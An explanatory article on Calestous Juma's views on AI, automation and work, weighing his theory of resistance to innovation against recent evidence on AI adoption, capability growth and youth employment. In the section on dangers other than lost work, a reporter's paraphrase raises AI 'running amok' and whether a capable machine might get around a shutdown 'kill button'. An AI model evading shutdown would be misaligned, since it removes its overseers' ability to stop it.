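# Calestous Juma on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of work

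## Who Calestous Juma was and what Juma said about AI

Calestous Juma (1953–2017) was a Kenyan scholar of innovation policy, the study of how new technologies come into use and what governments can do about it. Juma taught at Harvard University and in 2016 published *Innovation and Its Enemies*, a history of opposition to new technologies from coffee to genetically modified salmon. Juma died seventeen months after the book's release, and in that time applied its history to artificial intelligence (AI) and robots, mainly to the fear that they will take people's jobs. Juma's comments on AI and robots are few, and most are only a few sentences long. They appear in short essays and interviews that also discuss tractors, mobile phones and Uber.

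Juma grew up on the Kenyan shore of Lake Victoria. He worked as a schoolteacher, then as a science and environment journalist for the *Daily Nation* newspaper, and earned a doctorate in science and technology policy at the University of Sussex in England. In 1988 he founded the African Centre for Technology Studies, a policy research institute in Nairobi. By the late 1990s he headed the secretariat of the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. He later joined Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. According to Thought Economics, a website of long interviews, he also co-chaired the African Union's high-level panel on science, technology and innovation. By 2017 he was co-chairing a second African Union panel, on emerging technologies.

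Juma died in December 2017, aged 64. In an obituary, The World (2017) described a life spent promoting new technologies in developing countries. It recalled that Juma liked to begin lectures with a slide of scrawny goats in the Somali bush, whose ribs were painted with their owners' mobile phone numbers. Juma often used mobile phones in Africa as an example of a technology that people adopted gladly, and they appear in three of the pieces on AI listed below.

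### How a quarrel over crops became a book

The idea for the book came out of Juma's work at the biodiversity convention, where Juma oversaw international negotiations in the late 1990s on how to regulate genetically modified crops. Juma described the experience to Washington Post journalist Steven Overly for *Humans once opposed coffee and refrigeration* (2016). Both camps were loud and stubborn, yet they seemed to share a goal. Supporters said the crops would reduce pesticide use, and environmentalists opposed the crops even though they had attacked pesticides for years. Juma concluded that the people who fight a technology are often people who might gain from it, and began to see the dispute as an example of an older pattern.

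Juma gave the World Academy of Sciences (TWAS) a more practical motive in its article *Innovation and Its Enemies*. He said that very few new technologies are ever used, because public discussion shifts from the problem that needs fixing to the technology itself.

Juma was himself involved in the crop dispute. The Boston Globe reported, from emails released under a public records request, that the seed company Monsanto approached Juma in August 2013 about writing in support of modified crops, and that Juma published an article on the risks of rejecting them in December 2014 without disclosing the contact. This does not make the book's history wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the puzzle that prompted the book, since the environmentalists look inconsistent only if pesticides were all they cared about. Juma's own explanation of resistance, that people fear losing income, identity,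 worldview or power, allows that they cared about more than pesticides.

The Belfer Center, the Kennedy School research centre where Juma directed a project on science, technology and globalization, described the book as a 16-year study in its press release *Why important innovations stall* (2016). Juma launched the book on 6 July 2016 in Montreal, at a conference of the International Joseph A. Schumpeter Society. The venue suited the subject because Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, had written as early as 1912 about the hostility that innovators meet. He also gave economics the idea of creative destruction, in which economies grow as new products and firms displace old ones.

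*Innovation and Its Enemies* covers nearly 600 years in nine case studies. The Belfer Center's page on the book lists them as coffee, the printing of the Koran in the Ottoman Empire, margarine, farm mechanization, electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded sound, genetically modified crops, and a genetically modified salmon. A chapter on creative destruction comes before them, and a chapter of lessons follows.

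Juma uses the history in the nine case studies to put current disputes in context, including those over AI, online learning, 3D printing, gene editing, drones and renewable energy. The press release names robotics and AI among the in-depth case studies, but AI is not one of the nine, and the table of contents has no such chapter. Juma's comments on AI therefore draw on research into subjects such as coffee, margarine and tractors. Juma too had doubts about whether lessons from those cases carry over to AI.

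### The record in date order

Juma's known statements on AI and automation begin in the week of the book's launch and end a month before Juma's death.

- 1 July 2016. Juma published the essay *Innovation and Its Discontents* with Project Syndicate, a service that supplies opinion pieces to newspapers. In the text, which The New Dawn of Liberia reprinted, Juma wrote that robots would before long learn faster than workers can be trained, and that some workers would go the way of the draft animal.
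- July 2016. The abstract of Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) opens with AI: its rise has revived a long-standing debate about technology and employment. The next sentence makes this one of many areas where fast technical advance brings both hope and fear.
- July 2016, after the launch. In an essay for the World Economic Forum, *Why do people resist new technologies?*, Juma began with a disagreement about the dangers of AI and went on to argue that society tends to reject technologies that substitute for our humanity and to welcome those that augment it.
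- July 2016, by the 22nd. In the Washington Post interview, Overly reported that Juma saw AI as a field where technologists had started to think about the social effects of their work.
- July 2016, by the 28th. Juma told Samantha Spooner of The Conversation, in *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, that AI would affect every aspect of human life and that machines could already learn some functions faster than workers can be retrained.
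- 2016 or 2017. In the undated Thought Economics interview, Juma named automation as a current controversy, beside Uber, driverless cars and drones, and left it there.
- 5 May 2017. Juma's essay for Quartz, *What innovation and technological disruption really means for Africa*, contains the prediction that robots and automation will enter every human activity and that no region will be able to keep them out.
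- 13 November 2017. Scientific American's *Jobs and Robots*, a reprint of an essay Juma wrote for The Conversation, has the fullest treatment. Juma argued that business models, more than any single technology, decide which jobs go, and that AI differs enough from past automation to make history a poor guide.

Two of the July dates are based on other outlets. The Conversation's page has no date, but the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why people oppose innovations like GMOs* (2016) excerpted the interview on 28 July 2016, so Juma had given it by then. Similarly, Consumerist's *3 Reasons We Don't Fully Embrace New Things Right Away* (2016) quoted the Washington Post interview on 22 July.

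The AI model Opus 4.6 wrote the 2026 text *Calestous Juma — On AI*, on the site You On AI, as a simulation of Juma's thinking, so the text is not evidence of what Juma thought. On the same site, *Juma's Final Prophecy* dates the remark about retraining to a "final interview" of 4 December 2017, but the remark comes from The Conversation's interview about the newly released book, more than sixteen months earlier.

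Juma made this point early, in the first of the pieces above, and repeated it in three others. Much of the list is publicity Juma gave for one book within a single month, so a claim that recurs across it is the same claim repeated. The two 2017 essays add something new because AI and automation are their main subject.

Juma wrote these pieces as a scholar of innovation and died almost five years before ChatGPT brought large language models into wide public use in November 2022. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Juma's examples were industrial robots in Chinese factories, the software that matches Uber drivers with riders, and driverless cars. Juma used "AI", "robots", "automation" and "machines" interchangeably in these pieces, often within a paragraph, and defined none of them. Juma said little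 about how the systems work beyond a passing line in *Jobs and Robots* about machines teaching one another to improve their algorithms. Juma came nearest to today's systems in a joking aside to The Conversation that AI would affect the making of top hats and, in the near future, the generation of cartoons. Citing Juma on the future of lawyers or programmers extends an argument that Juma made about other kinds of work.

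Juma also did not claim to see far ahead. When Thought Economics asked him where people would innovate most over the next half century, he answered that the need was for social and institutional innovation, and cited the physicist Niels Bohr's joke that prediction is very difficult, especially about the future.

### Dangers other than lost work

Some people's fears about AI have nothing to do with jobs. They think very capable machines might escape human control or even destroy humanity. Juma mentioned such fears three times, all in July 2016. Each time he was reporting other people's warnings, and he offered no account of what might go wrong, how it might happen, or how likely it was.

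The longest of the three opens the World Economic Forum essay. Juma wrote there that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, could not understand why people were not concerned about AI, and agreed with the entrepreneur Elon Musk that it could be one of the biggest threats to humanity's survival. Eric Horvitz, the head of research at Microsoft, disagreed. Juma did not say who was right or give either side's reasons. He treated the dispute as part of the concern about the "social and economic impacts" of AI, one of many controversies over emerging technologies, and then discussed why people resist new things at all. He attributed some scepticism about technology to our sense of what it means to be human. Powerful computers come up once more, in a joke that if they become too powerful, we can organize them into a committee, and that will finish them off.

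Gates and Horvitz disagreed about what AI might do, but Juma answered a different question, which was why people object to technologies. Explaining why people are afraid doesn't settle whether they are right to be. Juma knew this in general terms. TWAS reported that he said some innovations, among them asbestos and cigarettes, had ended tragically, and that he complained that people then judge every new technology by those cases, even ones with a good safety record. According to the Belfer Center's press release, he called for more timely scientific assessment of benefits and risks. None of the pieces on AI attempts such an assessment, so readers can't tell from them whether AI is more like coffee or more like asbestos.

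The second remark is known only from a reporter's paraphrase. Juma complained to Overly that technologists focus on whether a thing works and neglect its effects on society. Overly then wrote that this might be changing, and that Juma cited AI as an example: worries about robots running amok had led to serious discussion of a "kill button" for shutting down an AI system, which Google and others were working on. Overly's paraphrase does not cover whether such a button would work or whether a capable machine might find a way around it.

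In The Conversation, Spooner asked which innovations now meeting resistance could do the most about problems such as poverty and climate change. Juma named solar power, the subject of his master's thesis in the 1980s, and then AI, so he first raised AI in the interview as something the world could gain from. He added that leading technologists and scientists, such as Gates and the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees, were voicing caution and urging society to think hard about the implications of such technologies.

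Juma concluded that the aim should be to find a new "modus vivendi" suited to the times, not to oppose the technology. The Latin phrase means an arrangement that lets parties in a dispute live side by side. Juma thus accepted that Gates and Rees had raised a serious concern, but did not say what the terms would be or what should happen if a machine turned out to be too dangerous to live beside. Earlier in the interview, Juma had said that technologies which learn faster than people can retrain would need to "be governed differently", again without saying how. Spooner next asked what the solution might be, and Juma returned to the fear of loss and people's sense that others have shut them out of a new technology, using genetically modified crops in Africa as an example.

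## Why fear of losing work recurs

Juma told The Conversation that people oppose a new technology because they expect to lose income, identity, worldview or power, not simply because it is new or because they know too little about it. Juma called this the perception of loss, and argued that it lay behind disputes as different as those over coffee and genetically modified crops. If Juma was right, the fear that AI will take jobs needs no special explanation, because some version of it should appear whenever a machine threatens to do work that earns someone a living.

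### How an objection forms

Juma gave his fullest explanation of this fear in the Quartz essay. People encounter a technology as part of a business model, which is the way an enterprise combines technologies, prices and labour to make money. Some expect to lose their livelihood, identity, health, community or sense of purpose because of that business model. Juma wrote that livelihoods are "often the primary trigger". He considered the other concerns equally important, but said that opponents often invoke them to strengthen their case.

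The book gives the example of margarine, which competed with butter. Dairy producers in the United States organized to fight it, and opponents claimed that it caused sterility, baldness and stunted growth. In "Change's Challengers", a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Alex Trembath quotes Juma's conclusion that challenges to new technologies are "often clothed in other concerns".

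The same steps apply to AI in a workplace. Suppose an insurance company buys software that can answer customers' calls. The company might use it to shorten queues, or to cut half the staff. Call handlers who expect the cuts worry first about their wages. Some would also lose work they are good at and proud of, and supervisors would lose authority as their teams shrank. The handlers' union then objects that the software gives wrong answers about what a policy covers. That may well be true, but if Juma's account is correct, the dispute began over these expected losses, so correcting the answers will not end it.

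Juma did not dismiss every complaint about safety or morals as a cover for financial interests, although this kind of explanation carries that risk. The launch press release, *Why important innovations stall*, lists vested interests as only one of four categories of objection. The others are intuition (such as disgust at a new food), psychological factors, and intellectual arguments, such as the view that robots in manufacturing are "dehumanizing". Juma also told Thought Economics that these tensions are not easy to reduce to a single factor. His claim is that financial concerns usually come first, so a given objection to AI still has to be judged on its merits.

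### What makes resistance stronger

Juma named two beliefs that intensify resistance to new technology. The first is that a small section of society will get the benefits while many people bear the risks. In the World Economic Forum essay, Juma gave this as the reason technologies promoted by large corporations often meet stiff opposition. The second belief is that the risks will come soon and the benefits much later. Juma wrote that telling a sceptical public that a technology will help future generations does not protect its promoters from the anger of the present generation.

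The insurance company could easily meet both conditions. Its owners keep the savings, while staff risk their jobs and customers risk bad advice. The redundancies come this year, and the better jobs that managers promise come later, if at all. Juma treated these beliefs mainly as causes of resistance. Trembath adds that they can also justify it, since resistance might sometimes be necessary when an innovation would profit a few people at the expense of many others.

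Juma argued that resistance also depends on whether a technology substitutes for "our humanity" or augments it. He said people embrace a technology that supports their desire for purpose, challenge and inclusion, even if it is expensive and keeps breaking down. His example was the early American tractor, which offered little advantage over a horse.

Tractors are an awkward example, though, because the press release lists them among the technologies that opponents attacked with smear campaigns. Tractors probably augmented some people and replaced others, since they let a farmer plough more land in a day but left a hired hand with less to do. Juma mentioned opposition in Kenya to machines that harvest tea, and told Thought Economics that improved farming methods can meet resistance if they threaten to replace labour, even when they promise higher productivity. Whether a machine augments or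 substitutes therefore depends on whose work one looks at. Software that drafts replies augments the call handler who uses it, but if it lets that handler do the work of three, it substitutes for the other two.

### Recorded music

Juma's fullest example of how a business model destroys jobs is recorded music, in the essay that Scientific American reprinted. He argued that recording technology threatened live musicians in the 1930s only when businesses combined it with radio broadcasting and jukeboxes. Hotels, restaurants and bars replaced their musicians with coin-operated machines, which were cheaper and spared the owners from dealing with a union. One recording could be played over and over without the musicians returning.

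Records also helped small bands and minority musicians, who had no access to large markets, reach niche audiences. New genres such as bebop emerged and eventually entered the mainstream. According to Juma, social objections came to be largely about monopoly power and less about the technology.

Most of those gains went to people other than the ones who lost. Juma wrote that early recording destroyed the jobs of "some" live musicians. In a study of American musicians, reviewed in H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music*, the historian James Kraft judged the effect on working musicians as a group "devastating". A hotel pianist without a job gained little from the success of bebop. This uneven outcome fits Juma's account of why people resist, but it also means we cannot judge from the music industry's growth whether the musicians were wrong to object.

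The American Federation of Musicians responded by banning its members from making records twice in the 1940s. *Sound Work* (2013) describes the union's complaint that records on radio and in jukeboxes were replacing live performers, which is close to Juma's own diagnosis. Brooks (1997) writes that the union's leader, James Petrillo, said the 1942 ban was meant to destroy the recording industry rather than win better wages. Targeting recording made sense because the union could not stop a bar owner from buying a jukebox, but it could try to cut off the supply of new records.

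### Do business models destroy jobs?

The union's tactic also shows a weakness in Juma's claim that business models, not a single technology, cause job losses. Without recordings there would have been no jukeboxes and no records on the radio. Recording was therefore a necessary cause of the losses, though not a sufficient one, since the phonograph had existed for about half a century before the 1930s. Juma is inconsistent on this point. He denies that recording itself threatened musicians' jobs, but in the next paragraph he states that the early recording of music destroyed some of them.

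Theatres are a harder case for Juma than bars. Ptak (2017), a bookseller writing about an advertisement that the union placed in *The Nation*, notes that recorded music in theatres replaced live accompaniment and eliminated the jobs of thousands of players, with no direct benefit to musicians. Theatre owners still made a choice, but once films came with their own sound, few had much reason to keep paying an orchestra.

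Juma's argument is most useful where firms could profit from the same technology in different ways, some of which keep more people in work. Blaming the business model explains little when nearly every firm would make the same choice. For example, if software handled insurance calls as well as a person at a tenth of the cost, an insurer that kept all its staff would struggle to match its rivals' prices.

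The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo ask whether a technology automates tasks that people already do or creates new tasks for them. Juma opened the Quartz essay with two of their studies. In the 2016 study, as Juma summarized it, they describe a correcting mechanism in which automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new, complex tasks. In the 2017 study, they estimate that robots have substantially reduced both jobs and pay in the United States. Juma thought the second study appeared to contradict the first. Both could be right, since the correction may exist and still be too slow or too weak to help the workers whom robots displace.

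*Building pro-worker AI* (2026), a paper from the Hamilton Project, takes the same approach further and divides technologies into five kinds:

- labour-augmenting technologies, which make workers better at tasks they already do;
- capital-augmenting technologies, which improve machines at tasks the machines already do;
- automating technologies, which move tasks from workers to machines;
- expertise-levelling technologies, which let new groups of workers do what once required a specialist;
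- technologies that create new tasks for people.

Only the last kind clearly makes human skills more valuable. Automation clearly does not, and the rest, including tools that augment workers, may or may not. This is a problem for Juma's simpler contrast, in which augmentation is the welcome kind of change. A specialist may dislike a tool that lets beginners do specialist work, even though it augments the beginners.

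The Hamilton Project paper also gives business a larger role than Juma did. It argues that leading firms expect a greater return from automating expertise than from creating new tasks, and that the AI field's aim of building machines that exceed all human capabilities also encourages such automation. Firms' incentives would then affect which machines are invented, as well as how a hotel or an insurer uses them. Juma was right that the effect on jobs depends on business decisions, but this does not make the inventions harmless, because those decisions include what to invent.

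### Perception and real loss

Juma told The Conversation that "perceptions, not actual evidence" drive resistance, but the frightened workers in his own examples were not mistaken. The hotel musicians lost their jobs, and Juma called Kenyan taxi drivers' losses to Uber "real and immediate".

Juma put this more carefully in the Thought Economics interview, saying that the fear of loss "is real because it is based on perceptions of reality". Juma added that education cannot remove this fear and in many cases may have sharpened people's ability to see where they stand to lose. People have to decide whether to resist a machine before anyone can know all its effects, so they act on what they expect, which may turn out to be right. Juma had good grounds for saying that perception drives resistance, but much weaker grounds for treating perception as opposed to evidence.

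The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Juma objected to the common use of their name for anyone who fears technology out of ignorance, and the press release describes their dispute as a clash of economic world views and moral values. Proof that the machines worked well would hardly have reassured them, because a machine that works well is a greater threat to the person it replaces. Juma told The Conversation that scientific evidence can intensify resistance if it does not address the underlying loss. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, notes that the economist David Ricardo, who wrote in the same period, also held that replacing labour with machinery often injured labourers.

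### Have attitudes changed in 600 years?

In a review on a personal blog, Winton Bates objected that the book neglects how attitudes to innovation have changed. Bates pointed to the "industrial enlightenment" described by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, which began in western Europe about 300 years ago. Since then, Bates argued, people who stood to lose from new products have not been very successful at protecting themselves from competition.

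In a reply beneath the review, Juma wrote that the case studies, which cover 600 years, show that public responses to new technologies "appear to be conserved". The number of technologies available has changed, but human beings have not changed in any discernible way, and "we have not found a way to reprogram the amygdala", a part of the brain involved in fear. Juma admitted to simplifying a little.

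Juma's answer to Bates simplifies a lot. Bates asked how societies treat innovation, and Juma answered by describing how individuals react to it. Both could be right, since people may fear loss as much as ever while laws and politics give them less power to stop innovation. Juma's nine case studies cannot settle this because he picked technologies that had caused controversy. They show that fear recurs, but finding out whether it has become rarer or less effective would also require counting the technologies that people accepted without resistance. An unchanged amygdala also cannot explain why Africans readily took up mobile phones but resisted genetically modified crops. Juma's account of who expects to lose explains both this difference and why fear recurs, since each new technology threatens a new set of people.

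### Evidence from attitudes to AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the perception of loss. In late 2024, the team surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Most also overestimated how many industrial robots their country had, and only about 12% guessed within five robots per 1,000 workers of the true figure.

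The researchers then gave some respondents a fictitious political statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and gave the rest none. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Nobody's job had changed, so this is good evidence that political messages alone can shift what people demand. It is less clear that expected job loss caused the increase, because the pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers. Respondents who wanted intervention also did not necessarily oppose AI, since the options included education and tax credits.

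Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Resistance inside companies may be more common but is harder to measure. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotage. However, the survey counted the use of unauthorized AI tools as sabotage, which is not clearly resistance to AI.

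In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. People who saw AI as a threat tended to think companies would use it to replace workers, and they preferred policies that delay or stop job losses. Those who expected AI to assist workers preferred help with adapting, such as retraining. Juma would predict this pattern, but the beliefs also follow party lines, so party loyalty may explain part of it.

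A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley fits Juma's argument less well. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that they asked 2,357 American adults for their views on 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI could do the job better and more cheaply. If people disliked substitution in general, support should have fallen, because a better machine is a stronger substitute. But respondents were mostly judging other people's jobs and had little to lose. They still rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists however well the machines performed, which is closer to Juma's idea of a technology that substitutes for our humanity.

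Workers' fears also conflict with consumers' interests. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to weigh changes in jobs against changes in prices. Respondents cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. People whose jobs are at risk may well care most about their livelihoods, but the wider public also wants cheaper goods, which may be one reason threatened trades so often fail to win protection.

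The evidence on Juma's condition about unequal benefits mostly shows that many people believe AI's benefits will be unequal. In *AI at Work* (2026), an Ipsos survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, 51% of American workers said that widespread AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives. In an October 2026 poll, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality from AI, and 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. The two opinions go together, as Juma would expect, but a comparison of parties cannot show that one causes the other.

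Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India to test whether work matters to people for more than its pay. Google DeepMind, one of Jacobs's two affiliations, supported the survey. It found that 26% of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, a third for the work itself, 23% for the company of others and 17% for the status. One in five said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Workers who cared mainly about pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects overall. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, political pessimism rose most steeply in those who valued work for purpose, community or status. This supports Juma's decision to list identity beside income, and it suggests that objections about meaning are often more than a way to strengthen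 a complaint about wages.

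## Why Juma thought AI differs from earlier machines

Juma concluded from nine case studies that people resist new technologies for much the same reasons in every century. But in a November 2017 essay, which Scientific American reprinted, he warned against using that history to forecast what automation will do to jobs. He wrote that the past still offers lessons but "has become a poor guide for emerging trends". He described the machines of the Industrial Revolution as "discrete technologies", each doing its own work, whereas inventors can combine today's machines and platforms. His example was 3D printing, which joined older mechanical techniques to digital ones and now has uses from engineering to medicine.

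Juma had already expressed this view in July 2016, when he told The Conversation that machines that outpace retraining were "largely unprecedented". He also said that AI, robotics, drones and gene editing worry people because their effects will probably differ in kind from those of the past, when large sections of society had enough time to adjust. The book's abstract, on the Belfer Center's list of publications, mentions "exponential advances in technology". Juma developed these remarks into an argument in the two essays of 2017.

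In the same interview Juma said that the dynamics of resistance had hardly changed in 600 years. This is compatible with his view that AI differs from earlier machines, because history could be a good guide to how people react when they expect a loss even if it is a bad guide to how fast the loss arrives and whether they can recover from it. The historian Michael Burleigh raised a broader doubt in an article that discussed Juma's work, asking whether historical analogies are irrelevant to "transformations that are total" (Burleigh 2017).

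In the Quartz essay, Juma accepted that new technologies have created jobs as well as destroyed them, and he expected this to continue. His claim was that people who lose their jobs may not be able to move into the new ones in time, which is narrower than a prediction that work will end.

Juma seems to have overestimated how well workers adjusted in the past, though. He offered no evidence that workers in earlier centuries had enough time to adjust, and the hotel musicians of the 1930s, one of his own examples, did not adjust well. If many workers also failed to recover from the effects of older machines, the difference between then and now is one of degree.

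### The differences Juma listed

Juma named three differences between past and present automation in the Quartz essay and four in *Jobs and Robots*. The two lists overlap, and the table pairs them by subject.

| Subject | Quartz essay, May 2017 | *Jobs and Robots*, November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Robots and automation will enter every human activity | Firms are adopting robots much faster than they adopted recorded music |
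| Geography | No region can isolate itself | Supply chains carry the effects, and the fear, across the world |
| Pace of improvement | Change is exponential, and disruption follows soon after a technology arrives | Machines improve exponentially, while people learn at a slow, linear pace |
| Time to adapt | Retraining is no longer an answer for everyone | Effects arrive within very short periods, because machines learn new tasks faster than workers can retrain |

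Juma supported these points with examples rather than measurements, and some of the examples are weak. He said Chinese manufacturers were buying robots quickly because wages were rising. That makes sense, but it also implies that firms have less reason to buy robots where wages stay low, so automation could reach some regions much later than others. Juma also used Boeing as an example of a global supply chain, in which a change in how the company builds aircraft affects suppliers in many countries. But he added that these suppliers must coordinate to make such a change, which could just as easily slow it down.

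Uber is a better example of speed. In 2017 it was less than ten years old, and taxi drivers on several continents were already fighting it. It could spread so fast because it combined existing technologies, such as cars, satellite positioning and matching software. But it is an odd example of automation, because a person still drives the car and Kenyan taxi drivers were losing income to other drivers.

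Juma's contrast between machines that improve exponentially and people who improve linearly is harder to assess because it compares a whole field with a single worker. In the field, thousands of researchers build on each other's work and, Juma added, machines increasingly help to improve one another. The worker's concern is how far the machines advance in the time it takes to qualify for another job.

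### From a machine's ability to a lost job

Juma often moved quickly from what machines can learn to what workers will lose, but at least three things have to happen in between. At the insurance company, the software first has to be able to answer customers' calls. The company then has to buy it and reorganize the work around it. Finally, the company has to choose to cut staff rather than answer more calls or move the call handlers to other tasks. Juma discussed the second step and argued that competition forces firms to adopt the technology, but the essays contain no evidence on how long adoption takes.

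Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study, which Juma cited, concerns the last step. They compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some with many jobs in industries that were adopting robots, such as car making, and others with few. To separate technical progress from conditions specific to America, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. In the 2017 working paper, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The final version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, gave estimates of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%.

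The study supports the fear that robots can reduce a community's jobs and pay, but not the idea that history is no longer useful. Its data end ten years before Juma wrote and cover an earlier generation of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also did not test whether the displaced workers could retrain.

There is better evidence on adoption for today's AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted between February and April 2026. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code). Few firms had heard of this technology before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so its fast spread agrees with Juma's claim about speed. However, the use was often shallow. Firms used AI mainly in support functions, only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains, and 38% of firms said the main obstacle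 to using it more was a lack of uses for it.

Genre and Parpais also found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor at the French Treasury, still describes adoption by firms as modest, which it gives as one reason researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Adoption looks fast if one counts every firm that has tried AI, but modest if one counts only the firms that have reorganized work around it, which are the only ones likely to cut many jobs.

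### Can machines outrun a two-year course?

Juma made a weaker and a stronger claim about retraining. The weaker one, in Quartz, is that the argument for retraining displaced workers "no longer holds universally true". This is almost certainly right, but it was probably right in 1930 too, since retraining can never have worked for everyone. It therefore cannot be what makes AI different. The stronger claim is that machines learn new tasks faster than people can train for them. Juma wrote this in the present tense in both 2016 and 2017, but did not name a machine or an occupation for which it was true.

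METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since produced measurements that bear on the stronger version. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

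In March 2025 the best AI models could complete tasks that take a professional about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update added much longer tasks, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A worker who lost a job and started a two-year programming course in March 2025 would still have had four months left when the update appeared, and could reasonably have wondered whether the skills from the first term were still worth anything to an employer.

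METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Juma's claim is about speed, so it depends on the doubling time.

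Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to be careful with the word "exponential". Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the time horizon is not always a steady gain in ability. However, this cannot explain the growth since March 2025, which started above the 2 to 30 minute range.

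A bigger problem is that METR's time horizon covers tasks whose answers a computer can check. Faisal reports that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, which are harder to mark. Staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although the best recent model was "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year before. Faisal also cites the author Ramez Naam, who calculated time horizons for real work from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, more than 30 times shorter than METR's chart would suggest.

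Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, a research institute. Hong gave six models, including the two named in the title, real tasks from the institute's work, and none met its standard for employees. So Juma was right about the speed of machine learning on software tasks with checkable answers, but the claim is much less secure for other work. Juma was also writing largely about industrial robots, and progress in software is weak evidence of how fast a robot learns to handle parts in a factory.

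Retraining fails in the way Juma feared only if machines take over the new occupation as well as the old one, however quickly they learned the old one. Suppose a call handler loses her job to software that learned to answer calls in a week, and she spends two years training to investigate suspicious claims. Her prospects depend on whether the software has also learned to investigate claims by the time she finishes, and whether insurers have started using it for that. METR's results make such a takeover more plausible for programming, which was until recently a common suggestion for people who needed a new career, but they do not show it for nursing or plumbing.

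### Who has lost work so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found no widespread job losses from AI in records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Juma expected the effects of automation to arrive over very short periods and leave little room to adapt, but for the workforce as a whole, three and a half years of increasingly capable AI have not had that effect.

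Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP records do. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) had already called the AI diagnosis flawed in a response to an earlier version of the paper. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against interest rates as the explanation.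 The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to complement their work. This resembles Juma's distinction between technologies that substitute and those that augment. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

French evidence is similar. In Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or help with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Yet employers were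 also ending fewer contracts, and total staff numbers at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from those at other firms.

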